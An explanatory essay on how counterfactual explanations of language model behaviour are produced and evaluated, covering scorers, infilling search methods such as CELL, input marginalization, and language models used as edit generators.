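# Which model should write the counterfactuals that explain a language model's behaviour

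## What a counterfactual explanation of a language model consists of

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a decision by describing a small change in the circumstances that would have led to a different one. Suppose a bank's software turns down a loan application from someone who earns £30,000 a year. The explanation might be that the bank would have offered the loan if the applicant earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell used this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), where they proposed such explanations to help people understand an automated decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. The applicant doesn't need to know how the software works internally.

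Counterfactual explanations also work for a language model, a program that takes a text (the prompt) and produces another text in reply. The explanation consists of a changed prompt and the changed answer. A computer can vary the income on a loan form by raising a number, but changing a prompt requires new wording, which can come from a person, a search that uses a small text-filling model, a second language model, or the model whose answer needs explaining. The explanation's value depends on who or what writes the edit and on how one decides that the answer has changed.

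### The closest input with a different output

Write $x$ for the original input, $f$ for the model and $f(x)$ for its output. The counterfactual $x^*$ is the closest input that gets a different output:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

The distance $d$ measures the size of the edit. For text, it is often the number of words one must insert, delete or replace. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) illustrates the definition with a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The classifier labels "I liked the movie" positive and "I hated the movie" negative, so the verb matters to its decision.

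The term "closest" comes from philosophy. On David Lewis's account, "if S had been the case, Q would have been the case" is true when Q holds in the possible world most like ours in which S holds. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) traces the machine-learning definition back to this account and notes that Lewis himself thought similarity between worlds was its weak point. Choosing $d$ raises the same problem of defining similarity.

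With numerical inputs, a computer can look for $x'$ in small steps. Wachter and colleagues minimise

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $y'$ is the output one would like to see. The squared term pulls the candidate towards that output, the distance pulls it back towards the original, and they raise $\lambda$ until the output comes close enough to $y'$. Words do not directly allow this, since no sentence lies a hundredth of the way from "liked" to "hated". Hence the need for a generator, meaning whatever writes the changed input.

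A good counterfactual is valid, minimal and plausible. It is valid if running the model on the edited input gives a different output. It is minimal if no smaller edit would have had the same effect, and plausible if a person might write the edited input.

A counterfactual explanation depends on the edit being minimal. Freiesleben imagines a rejected applicant who is shown an alternative application that would have succeeded, in which the gender has changed from female to male along with the details that mattered. Gender played no part in the decision, yet it now looks like a cause. An edit that is larger than necessary shows that a set of changes is enough to alter the outcome, but not which of those changes were responsible. In practice nobody can check every smaller edit of a sentence, so *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues,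 2026) measures how close the edited texts stay to the originals and doesn't claim that the edits are the smallest possible. However, Wang, Qiu and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) that smaller edits typically change the label less often.

A search for counterfactuals can return implausible ones. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score, then searched for the change that would bring each prediction to the average. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search proposed a grade-point average of 8.4 for a student who had 2.7. Scaling each variable by its usual spread mostly fixed this, so changing $d$ alone changed the explanations of the same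 network.

In the law-school case, when the search allowed only valid values for race, the counterfactuals for black students always changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it shows only one of possibly many dependencies. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several counterfactuals.

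### When the output is a text

A classifier picks its output from a fixed list, so anyone can check whether $f(x')$ differs from $f(x)$. A language model that answers an open question returns sentences, and almost any edit to the prompt will change at least one word in them. Nearly every edit would therefore satisfy the condition in the formula if we read it literally, so we also need a criterion for which differences count.

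Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, hand that job to a scoring function, or scorer, which the user chooses. Their general form is

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad g\big(x, f(x), f(x')\big) \geq \delta$$

The scorer $g$ takes the original prompt, the original answer and the new answer, and returns a number. The search looks for the smallest edit that brings this number up to the threshold $\delta$. The classifier is a special case where $g$ is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match, and $\delta$ is 1. Luss and colleagues measure $d$ by counting how many times they have blanked out a piece of the prompt and filled it with new text.

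A scorer can also look at one answer at a time. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) attach a classifier, such as one that detects toxic language, to the language model's output and treat the two as a single system. They then ask what in the prompt leads to toxic output, and they frame the question in terms of probabilities because the same prompt can produce different answers. When their scorer looks for contradictions, Luss and colleagues instead ask why the model gave this answer and not one that contradicts it. These are different questions, because a prompt edit could answer either one without answering the other.

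An invented drug makes the scorer's influence visible. Suppose a language model responds to three versions of a question as follows.

| Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the drug safe for children | The drug is safe for children |
| Is the drug safe for children with asthma | The drug is not safe for children |
| Is the drug safe for children please | Kids can take this medicine without risk |

Anyone who wants to know why the model called the drug safe will pick the asthma edit, which reverses the answer. A scorer that counts shared words ranks the polite edit higher, because "not safe" differs from the original answer by only one word, while the answer to the polite question shares no words with it. The formula also favours the polite edit on distance, since it adds one word ("please") and the asthma edit adds two ("with asthma"). With that scorer and a high enough threshold, the search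 would return "please" as the reason for the model's answer.

The explanation would be right in a narrow sense, since adding "please" did change the wording and may well explain why the model wrote "children" instead of "kids". But it is worthless as an explanation of the verdict on safety. The model and the candidate edits are the same in both cases, and only the scorer differs. A counterfactual is therefore valid only with respect to a particular scorer, and an explanation that doesn't name the scorer is incomplete.

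### Four roles and two jobs

Producing and checking such an explanation involves four roles. The explained model is the one whose behaviour the explanation is about. The generator writes the changed prompt, the scorer assigns a number to the difference between answers or to a property of one answer, and the judge evaluates the finished counterfactual.

Luss and colleagues filled the roles with four separate models. They explained versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's openly available language model. Their generator was T5-large, a much smaller model of a type called an infiller, which fills gaps in a text. One of their scorers was a natural language inference (NLI) model, which decides whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The judge was Prometheus 2, a language model trained to compare texts against a stated criterion, in this case whether the edited prompt stayed close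 in meaning to the original.

Other set-ups merge some of the roles. Kalyvas and colleagues have one model label a text, edit it so that the label should change, and then label the edited version. The explained model is therefore also the generator, and scoring only requires comparing the two labels. Goethals and colleagues mostly need no model to write anything, because they replace words of the prompt with underscores, which mark for the language model where words were removed. *Truth or Twist?* (2025), a study of label flipping, keeps the generator and judge separate. There is good reason to separate the scorer and judge too, because the search will exploit any quirk in the scorer that steers it, and a judge with the same quirk will approve the result.

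The four roles involve two jobs that are easy to confuse, proposing an edit and establishing its effect. Any model can propose an edit. Shown the question about the drug, a second language model might well suggest that "with asthma" would reverse the answer, because texts about medicines often mention asthma as an exception. That suggestion is a guess about what the explained model will do, and it becomes an explanation once the explained model has received the new prompt and returned "not safe". The same applies when the explained model suggests the edit itself, because its prediction of how it would answer can differ from the answer it gives when asked the question.

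McAleese and Keane compared five methods of explaining a classifier built on BERT, an earlier and smaller language model. Prompting a large language model to edit the text produced natural sentences, but they frequently left the classifier's output unchanged. Older methods, which use the classifier's own gradients to find influential words, were effective at changing the output.

Luss and colleagues found a wider gap with open-ended answers. They asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama to modify each prompt, with as few edits as possible, so that the response would contradict the one it had already given. They then ran the edited prompts through the same model. An NLI model classified only 12 to 15 percent of the new answers as contradicting the old ones. Their own method, CELL, which runs each candidate edit and keeps the best, reached 75 to 85 percent. The comparison was hardly fair to Llama,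 which had a single attempt per prompt, while CELL had many and an NLI model to guide it. Llama's result still gives some idea of how reliable untested edits are.

Testing the edit on another model does not show that the explained model's label has changed. In the work that Wang and colleagues survey, human annotators, a fine-tuned classifier or a vote among several models may check the new label. Unless the checker is the explained model, the check shows only that people or another classifier now label the text negative, and the explained model may still label it positive.

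### Changing the prediction and changing the truth

Such checks make sense for counterfactual data augmentation, a different purpose that much of the literature on text counterfactuals pursues. People edit training examples so that the correct label changes, then train a classifier on both versions so that it learns which words matter. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), which defines the procedure by this change of label, shows how it can backfire. If annotators always turn an entailment into a non-entailment by inserting a negation, the trained model will rely on negation alone.

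Editing by hand is slow. Wang and colleagues cite a project in which modifying and verifying each text took four to five minutes and cost about $0.80. That makes automatic generators attractive, but someone must then determine the new text's correct label, which *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) treats as its core problem.

Counterfactuals written as training data are sometimes confused with those written to explain a model. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) has GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a "counterfactual explanation" of a sentence by making the smallest change that flips its true sentiment, which is given in the instructions. For example, "I love this movie" becomes "I dislike this movie". The instructions include no model's prediction. The new sentence may be excellent training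 data, but it explains nothing about a model until someone runs that model on it.

In the drug example, the prediction is the model's answer about children with asthma. Whether that answer is true is a question for pharmacologists, and a counterfactual explanation does not address it. If the drug is in fact safe for these children, "with asthma" still explains the model's behaviour and also reveals a mistake in it.

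A counterfactual also counts as an adversarial example if it is close to the original input and the model gets it wrong. Researchers disagree about how the two notions relate. Wachter and colleagues called the smallest image change that alters a classifier's label "a counterfactual by a different name", since the same optimisation finds both. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) later identified conditions under which popular methods for the two are equivalent, in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*.

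Freiesleben objects with the example of a handwritten-digit classifier that never errs. The closest image to a given 3 that it labels differently might be a 9. That image is a good counterfactual, but the classifier has no adversarial examples because it makes no mistakes. The argument is sound, and it distinguishes the two concepts even where the same algorithm finds both. An adversarial example must be misclassified but need not be the closest such input, whereas a counterfactual must be the closest input with a different label but may be classified correctly.

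| | The model's answer | The correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | must change | may change or stay the same |
| Counterfactual training example | does not matter | must change |
| Adversarial example | changes and is wrong | usually stays the same |

"Counterfactual" can also refer to what the same model would have generated, with the same random draws, from another input or after an intervention on its internals. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, study counterfactuals of this kind. A counterfactual explanation needs only fresh runs on the edited prompt. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that the methods for holding the randomness fixed favour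 answers close to the original, which makes good explanations harder to find.

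## Searching for prompt edits with a separate infilling model

CELL, the method of Luss and colleagues, generates prompt edits with a simple infilling model, T5, and tests many of them. T5 only picks words that fit the text around each gap. It has no information about the explained model or the kind of answer the user is looking for, so the search has to find the edits that lead to such an answer.

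IBM's *CELL Quick Start*, a demonstration that accompanies the public code, explains an answer from Flan-T5-large, a small model trained to follow instructions. When asked "What is the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles?", the model answers "Airline". A simpler version of the algorithm, m-CELL (the "m" stands for myopic), explains this answer as follows.

1. It splits the prompt into pieces of consecutive words. With two words per piece, this prompt gives seven pieces, including "the best", "way to" and "New York".
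2. It blanks out each piece in turn, and T5 fills the gap. In one of the seven edited prompts, "way to" becomes "price to".
3. It runs the explained model on all seven. The question about the best price gets the answer "$1,099".
4. The scorer, here an NLI model, compares each new answer with "Airline". It labels "$1,099" a contradiction.
5. If the best score reaches the threshold, the search returns that prompt and its answer. Otherwise it keeps the best edited prompt and repeats the procedure on the remaining pieces.

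This run ended after one round and seven calls to the explained model. The resulting explanation is that the model answered "Airline" because it would have answered "$1,099" if the question had been about the best price. This is true but close to useless, because a price answers a different question and so doesn't contradict a means of transport. Nothing in the procedure stops T5 from changing the question, since "best price" is as fluent as "best way".

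The same thing happens in IBM's *CELL for Natural Language Generation*, where a model answers "play dough" to the question "What are the most popular activities for children for elementary school age?" CELL replaced "popular activities" with "important foods", and the answer became "a balanced diet". m-CELL instead replaced "for children" with "online", and the answer became "wikihow". The scorer in these runs rates how helpful each answer is as a reply to the original question. Any model's advice about diet would be a poor reply to a question about activities, so changing the subject is an easy way to pass the threshold.

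Some edits are more informative. Llama-3.1-8B suggested that political trends are complex when a prompt mentioned right-wing conservatism, but gave the opposite answer when the prompt mentioned only conservatism. In another case, the model gave an uninformative reply when asked about the worst part of its job and a proper one when asked about the most important part. Luss and colleagues attribute the second case to guardrails, the training that makes a model avoid certain subjects.

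### Working within a budget

The myopic search extends a strategy that Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2022) used to explain text classifiers in *Let the CAT out of the bag*. The number of calls grows quickly with the length of the prompt. A prompt with $n$ pieces needs $n$ calls in the first round, $n-1$ in the second and so on, up to $n(n+1)/2$ in total. That is 210 calls for 20 pieces and 20,100 for the 200 pieces of a 400-word news article.

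CELL takes a limit on the number of calls, $B$, and uses more of them on edits around the best prompts it has found so far. Each round starts from a few seeds, which are prompts with at least one piece already replaced. Some seeds come from the original prompt and others from edits made in earlier rounds. CELL edits each seed further, runs the explained model on the results and keeps the best ones.

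With a budget of 50 calls, the formulas give $B/\log B$, or about 12 calls, for the first round. CELL begins with four seeds and tries one more edit on each, then keeps the two best prompts and tries three edits on each. That comes to ten calls, the number IBM reports for its run with this budget. When Luss and colleagues explained summaries of news articles, they had to stop m-CELL after two minutes per article, while the number of calls CELL made levelled off as the articles got longer.

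CELL's economy with model calls makes its explanations less minimal. In the published algorithm, CELL scores a prompt only after editing a seed that already contains an edit, so every candidate has at least two replaced pieces. It never checks whether all of them were necessary. In the example about children's activities, CELL changed "popular activities" to "important foods" and also shortened "What are" to "are". The missing "What" probably had no effect, yet the explanation lists it as one of two modifications. Undoing each replacement in turn and running the model again would show whether both were needed, and would take only two extra calls.

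### How often the search succeeds

The main test used 500 prompts from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of questions for studying how chatbots handle moral matters. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the search found an edit that crossed the scorer's threshold. Edit distances are fractions of the prompt's word count. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are below.

| Scorer | Words per piece | Flip rate, m-CELL | Flip rate, CELL | Edit distance, m-CELL | Edit distance, CELL |
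|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 1 | 85% | 89% | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Preference | 2 | 90% | 95% | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Preference | 3 | 88% | 95% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Contradiction | 1 | 56% | 58% | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Contradiction | 2 | 59% | 71% | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Contradiction | 3 | 54% | 68% | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The choice of scorer matters far more than the choice of search. It is easy to find a prompt that gets a less preferable answer, perhaps because any change of subject will do, but much harder to find one that gets a contradictory answer. The same is true for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where CELL's flip rate reaches 95 percent for preference and 79 percent for contradiction. CELL does noticeably better with two words per piece than with one, but a third word makes the edits larger without making them more successful.

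CELL usually has a higher flip rate than m-CELL but makes slightly larger edits, as expected from a search that starts with two replacements. Luss and colleagues note that methods for explaining classifiers reach higher flip rates, but many of those methods have access to the classifier's gradients, while CELL works only from text.

### What the comparison with Llama shows

CELL beat the baseline, a single attempt by Llama-3.1-8B to edit each prompt, by more than 60 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B was also the model being explained, so the baseline counterfactuals were self-generated. This might suggest that a small, separate infilling model produces better explanations of Llama's behaviour than Llama does.

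The number of attempts alone could account for a gap of this size. Suppose a single edit by Llama succeeds 13 percent of the time, and suppose that repeated attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then

$$1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 0.75$$

which is the lower end of CELL's range. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because some prompts resist every edit, so ten attempts would achieve less than this. On the other hand, Llama could also look at the scores of its failed edits and improve on them, as CELL does. Luss and colleagues did not test either condition. Their comparison therefore shows that search with feedback beats a single guess, and it leaves open whether T5 is a better generator than Llama.

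A fair test would put both generators into the same search with the same number of calls. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) describes such a search for tabular data, such as loan applications, with a fixed number of calls to the language model. The model proposes several changes at a time, a program checks them against the constraints and queries the classifier, and the results guide the next proposals. Results on tables are weak evidence about prompts, but the same design would work for prompts, and T5 and Llama could each be used as the proposer.

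The evaluation also favours CELL, because CELL's search and the evaluation both used an NLI model to identify contradictions. The only one that Luss and colleagues report using is a version of DeBERTa, so the same model almost certainly did both. Any answer that this model wrongly labels a contradiction, as happened with "$1,099", ends the search and counts as a success, whereas the baseline can benefit from such mistakes only by chance.

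The preference scorer certainly both guided the search and measured the result. It rated CELL's answers as less preferable than the baseline's by 0.12 to 0.20 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference. When CELL searched for contradictions instead and the preference scorer measured the outcome, the difference fell to between 0.04 and 0.08. Part of that drop is natural, because a contradictory answer isn't necessarily less helpful.

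Related work by some of the same researchers gives a clearer idea of how much a shared scorer inflates results. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) ranked the parts of a news article by their importance for a model's summary, using several scorers to build the rankings and three to evaluate them. For two of the three, the rankings built with the same scorer generally came out best. However, the paper's method sometimes beat a rival even when the evaluation used the rival's scorer rather than its own. A shared scorer is therefore an advantage, but a method can win without it, and a gap of more than 60 percentage points is probably at least partly real.

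Separating the two models takes little extra work. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which compares ways of writing counterfactual versions of student essays, uses an OpenAI model as its scorer and takes its proprietary generators from Anthropic, in case the scorer favours text from its own family. CELL would only have needed a second NLI model to count the contradictions.

The evaluation found contradictions in 75 to 85 percent of cases, but CELL's own flip rate for the same model and scorer was at most 71 percent. A likely reason is that CELL returns its best attempt when the budget runs out, and that attempt can miss the search's threshold but still be labelled a "contradiction". The comparison also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and CELL's rate was highest at the higher settings.

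Prometheus 2, which compared the prompts themselves, rated CELL's edits closer in meaning to the original in 51 to 61 percent of cases and the baseline's in 36 to 48 percent. This lead is modest and doesn't depend on the NLI model.

### When the infiller puts the original word back

In IBM's example, CELL (not m-CELL) reported two modifications when explaining the answer "Airline". One changed "way to" to "price to". The other changed nothing, because T5 filled the gap left by "to Los" with the same words, and hardly anything else fits between "New York" and "Angeles".

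When an infiller restores the original word, the edit tests nothing, and an earlier method called input marginalization shows how badly this can distort an explanation. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method to measure how much each word contributes to a classifier's decision. Kim and colleagues argued against simply removing the word and seeing how far the classifier's confidence falls, because removal produces text unlike anything in the classifier's training data. In their example, the review "It's also, clearly, great fun.", replacing the second comma with an empty placeholder lowered the probability of a positive label from 0.979 to 0.890, which makes the comma look important.

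They proposed to fill the gap with every plausible word and take the average. Write $x_{-i}$ for the sentence without its $i$-th word, $v$ for a candidate replacement and $f$ for the classifier's probability of the original label. The average is

$$\bar f_i = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, v)$$

where BERT supplies $p(v \mid x_{-i})$, the probability that $v$ belongs in the gap. The word's contribution is the difference between $f(x)$ and $\bar f_i$, after converting both to log-odds. In the example, putting "not" in place of the comma would lower the classifier's probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it barely affects the average.

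The trouble is that the sum includes the original word. Let $q$ be the probability that BERT gives to it, and let $f_{\text{alt}}$ be the average output over the alternatives. Then

$$f(x) - \bar f_i = f(x) - \big[q f(x) + (1-q) f_{\text{alt}}\big] = (1-q)\,\big[f(x) - f_{\text{alt}}\big]$$

If BERT restores the original word with probability 0.9, input marginalization measures only a tenth of the effect of replacing it with a different word. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive, but only 0.15 when another word replaces "brilliant". The replacement lowers the probability by 0.80, but input marginalization finds a drop of 0.08. The ratio is exactly one tenth only for probabilities; in log-odds, which Kim and colleagues use, the measured effect in this example is 22 percent of the full effect, which is still a severe understatement.

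Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that this happens often. On three datasets, BERT's first choice for a gap was the original word 49 to 65 percent of the time, and in those cases BERT gave it an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. In one of their examples, a classifier has to decide whether a sentence about preparing hot air balloons for takeoff contradicts a sentence about preparing cars for racing. The balloons are the reason for the contradiction, but BERT predicts "hot" from "air balloons" with probability 0.9997 and the other two words almost as easily, so all three get scores near zero. The scores stayed near zero when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's final layer three times, so for these words the method was measuring how well BERT predicts English text rather than how the classifier behaves.

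Input marginalization had looked successful in a test by Kim and colleagues, which replaced the highest-ranked words one after another and measured how fast the classifier's confidence fell. To avoid unnatural text, they let BERT choose the replacements in the test as well. Pham and colleagues reproduced the result and then added a baseline that deletes each word. Lower numbers are better in this table.

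| Dataset | Words in the test | Input marginalization | Simple deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | BERT replaces them | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | The test deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | BERT replaces them | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | The test deletes them | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Each method does best when the test edits text the same way the method does. This is the same problem as the shared scorer, except that the method and the test share a generator instead.

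Pham and colleagues therefore turned to tests that don't favour either method as directly. They removed the highest-ranked words from all the film reviews, trained new classifiers on what was left and checked their accuracy, which should fall further if the removed words mattered more. Removing 10 percent of the words lowered accuracy from 92.6 to 74.6 percent for simple deletion and to 76.2 percent for input marginalization, which produces more natural text. For larger shares the two methods did not differ significantly. Simple deletion also agreed better overall with the words that people had marked as important, and its scores changed more when the classifier's final layer was random, as they should.

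Natural text did help one method, the widely used LIME, which repeatedly deletes about half of a text's words at random and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses. Deleting half the words lowered a film-review classifier's accuracy by 16 points, while deleting a single word lowered it by less than 4. When BERT filled the gaps, LIME's rankings did better in the retraining test, though they agreed slightly less with human judgement. An infiller seems worthwhile when the deletions would otherwise badly damage the text.

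CELL does not average over replacements, so a restored word cannot dilute the effect of a successful edit, but it does use up a call. If the infiller restores a certain piece 90 percent of the time, ten attempts to replace that piece have a 35 percent chance ($0.9^{10}$) of all failing, and a search limited to 50 calls will seldom try one piece that often. Predictable words will therefore appear less often in the explanations, however much the explained model relies on them. Longer pieces are harder to guess from their surroundings, which may be one reason why CELL's flip rate for contradictions rises from 58 to 71 percent when it uses two-word pieces instead of single words.

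The infiller also limits which edits the search can find. BERT puts exactly one word into each gap, while T5 and the similar model BART can put in several. For the question "Is the drug safe for children", BERT could replace "children" with "adults", but it could not write "children with asthma". T5 could, if its training made that phrase likely enough. If T5 never generates "asthma", the explanation cannot mention it, even if asthma is the one condition that would change the answer. The edits that CELL returns are still valid, because CELL has run the explained model on them.

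### Choosing a different infiller

Earlier editing systems dealt with this by training the generator for its task. MiCE, a 2021 system for explaining classifiers, fine-tunes its infiller to make edits that change the label. Polyjuice, from the same year, requires the user to specify a type of edit, such as a negation. Gilo and Markovitch say in *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) that neither system is guaranteed to change the classifier's label.

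Their own system starts from the closest training example that already has the desired label, so it always has something valid to return, and then searches for a closer one. It fine-tunes a separate infiller on the texts of each class. To turn a positive review into a negative one, it uses the infiller trained on negative reviews, which readily fills in "worst" where the original had "best". It also swaps in words that are unusually common in the target class. This makes the search efficient, but it ties the explanations more closely to the typical vocabulary of each class, so they could miss a classifier's reliance on an unusual cue.

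Changing the infiller in CELL is technically simple. Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025) include CELL in their *ICX360* toolkit, with BART as the default infiller and T5 as an option. They mention other infillers as a possible extension but do not compare BART with T5.

In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compare large language models as infillers. They keep LIME's masks but have a language model fill the gaps, telling it either to preserve or to change the classifier's label and to leave all other words as they are. They noticed that language models tend to choose fluent words that don't change the label, such as "poor" for "terrible", so their prompt forbids synonyms when the label should change. They explained BERT classifiers on 50 texts from each of three datasets and scored how well the method ranked the words that people had marked as important above the others. A perfect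 ranking scores 1, and a random ranking would score 0.5.

| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 fills the gaps | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash fills the gaps | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 fills the gaps | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients (no infiller) | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Standard LIME (deletes words) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

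Mihaila and colleagues conclude that the method's success does not depend on a particular language model. It beats standard LIME with all three models, but standard LIME is a weak baseline that ranks words worse than chance on two of the datasets. Against Integrated Gradients, which uses the classifier's internals, the result depends on the infiller. The new method wins or roughly ties on every dataset with Claude or Gemini, but loses on two of the three with GPT-4.1. Claude may have had an advantage, since the researchers tuned their prompts partly on annotations written by a Claude model. The scores also measure agreement with people's judgments of which words are important, and the classifier may rely on different words.

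The same experiment supports limiting what the generator can change. LLiMe, an earlier method in which a language model paraphrases the whole text, scored 0.44 on film reviews, compared with 0.68 for filling fixed gaps with Claude. A paraphrase changes vocabulary, tone and syntax together, so one cannot tell which change affected the classifier. LLiMe also failed to produce a valid explanation for 86 percent of the hate-speech examples, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked toxic paraphrases. T5 has no such filters, which matters when explaining how a model handles offensive prompts.

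Choosing to replace words rather than delete them can reverse the result of an evaluation. *ICE* (2026) evaluates explanations of language models by intervening on the words they single out, once by deleting words and once by replacing them with retrieved text. For explanations of Llama 3.2 based on its attention weights, the win rate on sentence pairs was 86 percent with deletion and 43 percent with replacement. On long film reviews, replacement gave the higher win rate for most models, including Llama 3.2, which scored 92 percent with replacement and 71 percent with deletion. The likely reason is that deleting most of a long review leaves too little normal text for the model to respond to, a problem Pham and colleagues also found with LIME.

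## Using a separate language model to write and test edits

T5 and BART fill a gap with text that fits the surrounding words. A large language model can also follow an instruction, such as "make the waiter friendly and leave the food alone", so the user can choose what to vary. It can make several edits together when one requires another. But it can still only estimate how the explained model will respond.

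### One attempt per text

The earliest methods of this kind prompted a language model for an edit that would change a classifier's label and accepted whatever edit it returned. Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Counterfactual Explanation Modules*, explained classifiers built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Their full method, FLARE, prompts the generator to identify abstract features that led to the label, such as tone, then to list the words that express them, and finally to change as few of those words as possible. A simpler version prompts only for the edit. The table gives the percentage of edits that changed DistilBERT's label.

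| Generator | Prompt | Film reviews | News topics | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Direct | 99.6 | 84.4 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4 | Three steps | 96.8 | 86.8 | 69.6 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | Direct | 59.2 | 49.0 | 56.4 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | Three steps | 85.6 | 38.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | Direct | 66.7 | 37.6 | 60.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | Three steps | 91.7 | 40.0 | 46.0 |

Listing the important words first helps the two weaker models with film reviews but hurts all three with sentence pairs, perhaps because most readers can pick out the words that make a review positive, while the label of a sentence pair depends on how the two sentences relate. If the list is wrong, it rules out the edits that would have worked.

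DistilBERT labelled one sentence pair, "A goofy looking woman is singing on stage" and "A woman is singing", as an entailment. With the direct prompt, ChatGPT 3.5 changed the second sentence to "A woman is not singing". With the three-step prompt, it changed the first to "A serious looking man is dancing on stage". Both edits changed the label to contradiction, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues prefer the second edit for its diversity. But the second edit is a worse explanation, because it changes the person's expression, gender and activity together, and the expression probably had nothing to do with the label.

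*Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), from the same group, introduced a simpler method called FIZLE. The naive version prompts the model for the edit directly, while the guided version first prompts it for the important words. McAleese and Keane ran both versions with GPT-4-Turbo on 1,000 texts from each of two datasets. One dataset pairs questions with sentences, and the classifier has to decide whether each sentence contains the answer.

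| Method | Label changed, film reviews | Label changed, question pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CLOSS (uses gradients) | 96% | 99% |
| HotFlip (uses gradients) | 63% | 88% |
| FIZLE, naive | 88% | 42% |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 26% |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 39% |

HotFlip picks the substitutions with the largest estimated effect on the classifier, whether or not they make sense. CLOSS uses BERT to generate plausible words and then chooses among them. FIZLE's texts were more natural than those from either method, as measured by how well GPT-2 could predict them.

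McAleese and Keane conclude that for some datasets one can't reliably tell which words matter without the classifier's gradients. That may be true of the question pairs, but access to gradients can't fully explain the results, since HotFlip has it and still did worse than FIZLE on film reviews. CLOSS and HotFlip also try many substitutions, while FIZLE writes only one text. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of gradients with that of the number of attempts, much as the comparison between CELL and Llama did.

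Feedback from the classifier could help FIZLE in two ways. Running the classifier on each edit and discarding the failures would leave only valid explanations, but more than half of the question pairs would have none. Telling GPT-4-Turbo which edits had failed and letting it try again might produce valid explanations for some of those pairs.

### Measuring the effect of one concept

An edit can be informative even if the label stays the same. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, use edits to measure how much a concept matters, such as the quality of service in a restaurant review. The explained model reads a review $x$ and returns a list of probabilities $f(x)$, one for each rating from one to five stars. The generator changes the service from bad to good and leaves the rest alone, which gives a new review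 $\tilde x$. The estimated effect of the service on this prediction is

$$f(\tilde x) - f(x)$$

and the average over many reviews estimates its effect on the model's predictions in general.

Their example is the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." A good edit is "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." Suppose this edit raises the probability of four or more stars from 0.40 to 0.85, an effect of 0.45. If the generator had instead written "Excellent lobster and friendly waiter" and the probability had been 0.75, the estimated effect would be 0.35, because it would include the effect of removing the praise for the decor. The second edit is as fluent as the first, and the explained model does give that output, so neither reading the text nor running the model reveals the mistake.

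The prompt therefore has to specify what the generator should hold fixed. Gat and colleagues start from a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which, usually drawn by an expert. A confounder influences both the concept of interest and other parts of the text, and the prompt tells the generator to leave it unchanged. A mediator is something the concept itself influences. In one of their examples, a patient reports a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. One disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, while a bad cough can also cause a sore throat. An edit that tests how the cough affects a diagnostic model should leave the loss of taste in the message. It should also keep the sore throat to measure the cough's direct effect, but let it change to measure the total effect.

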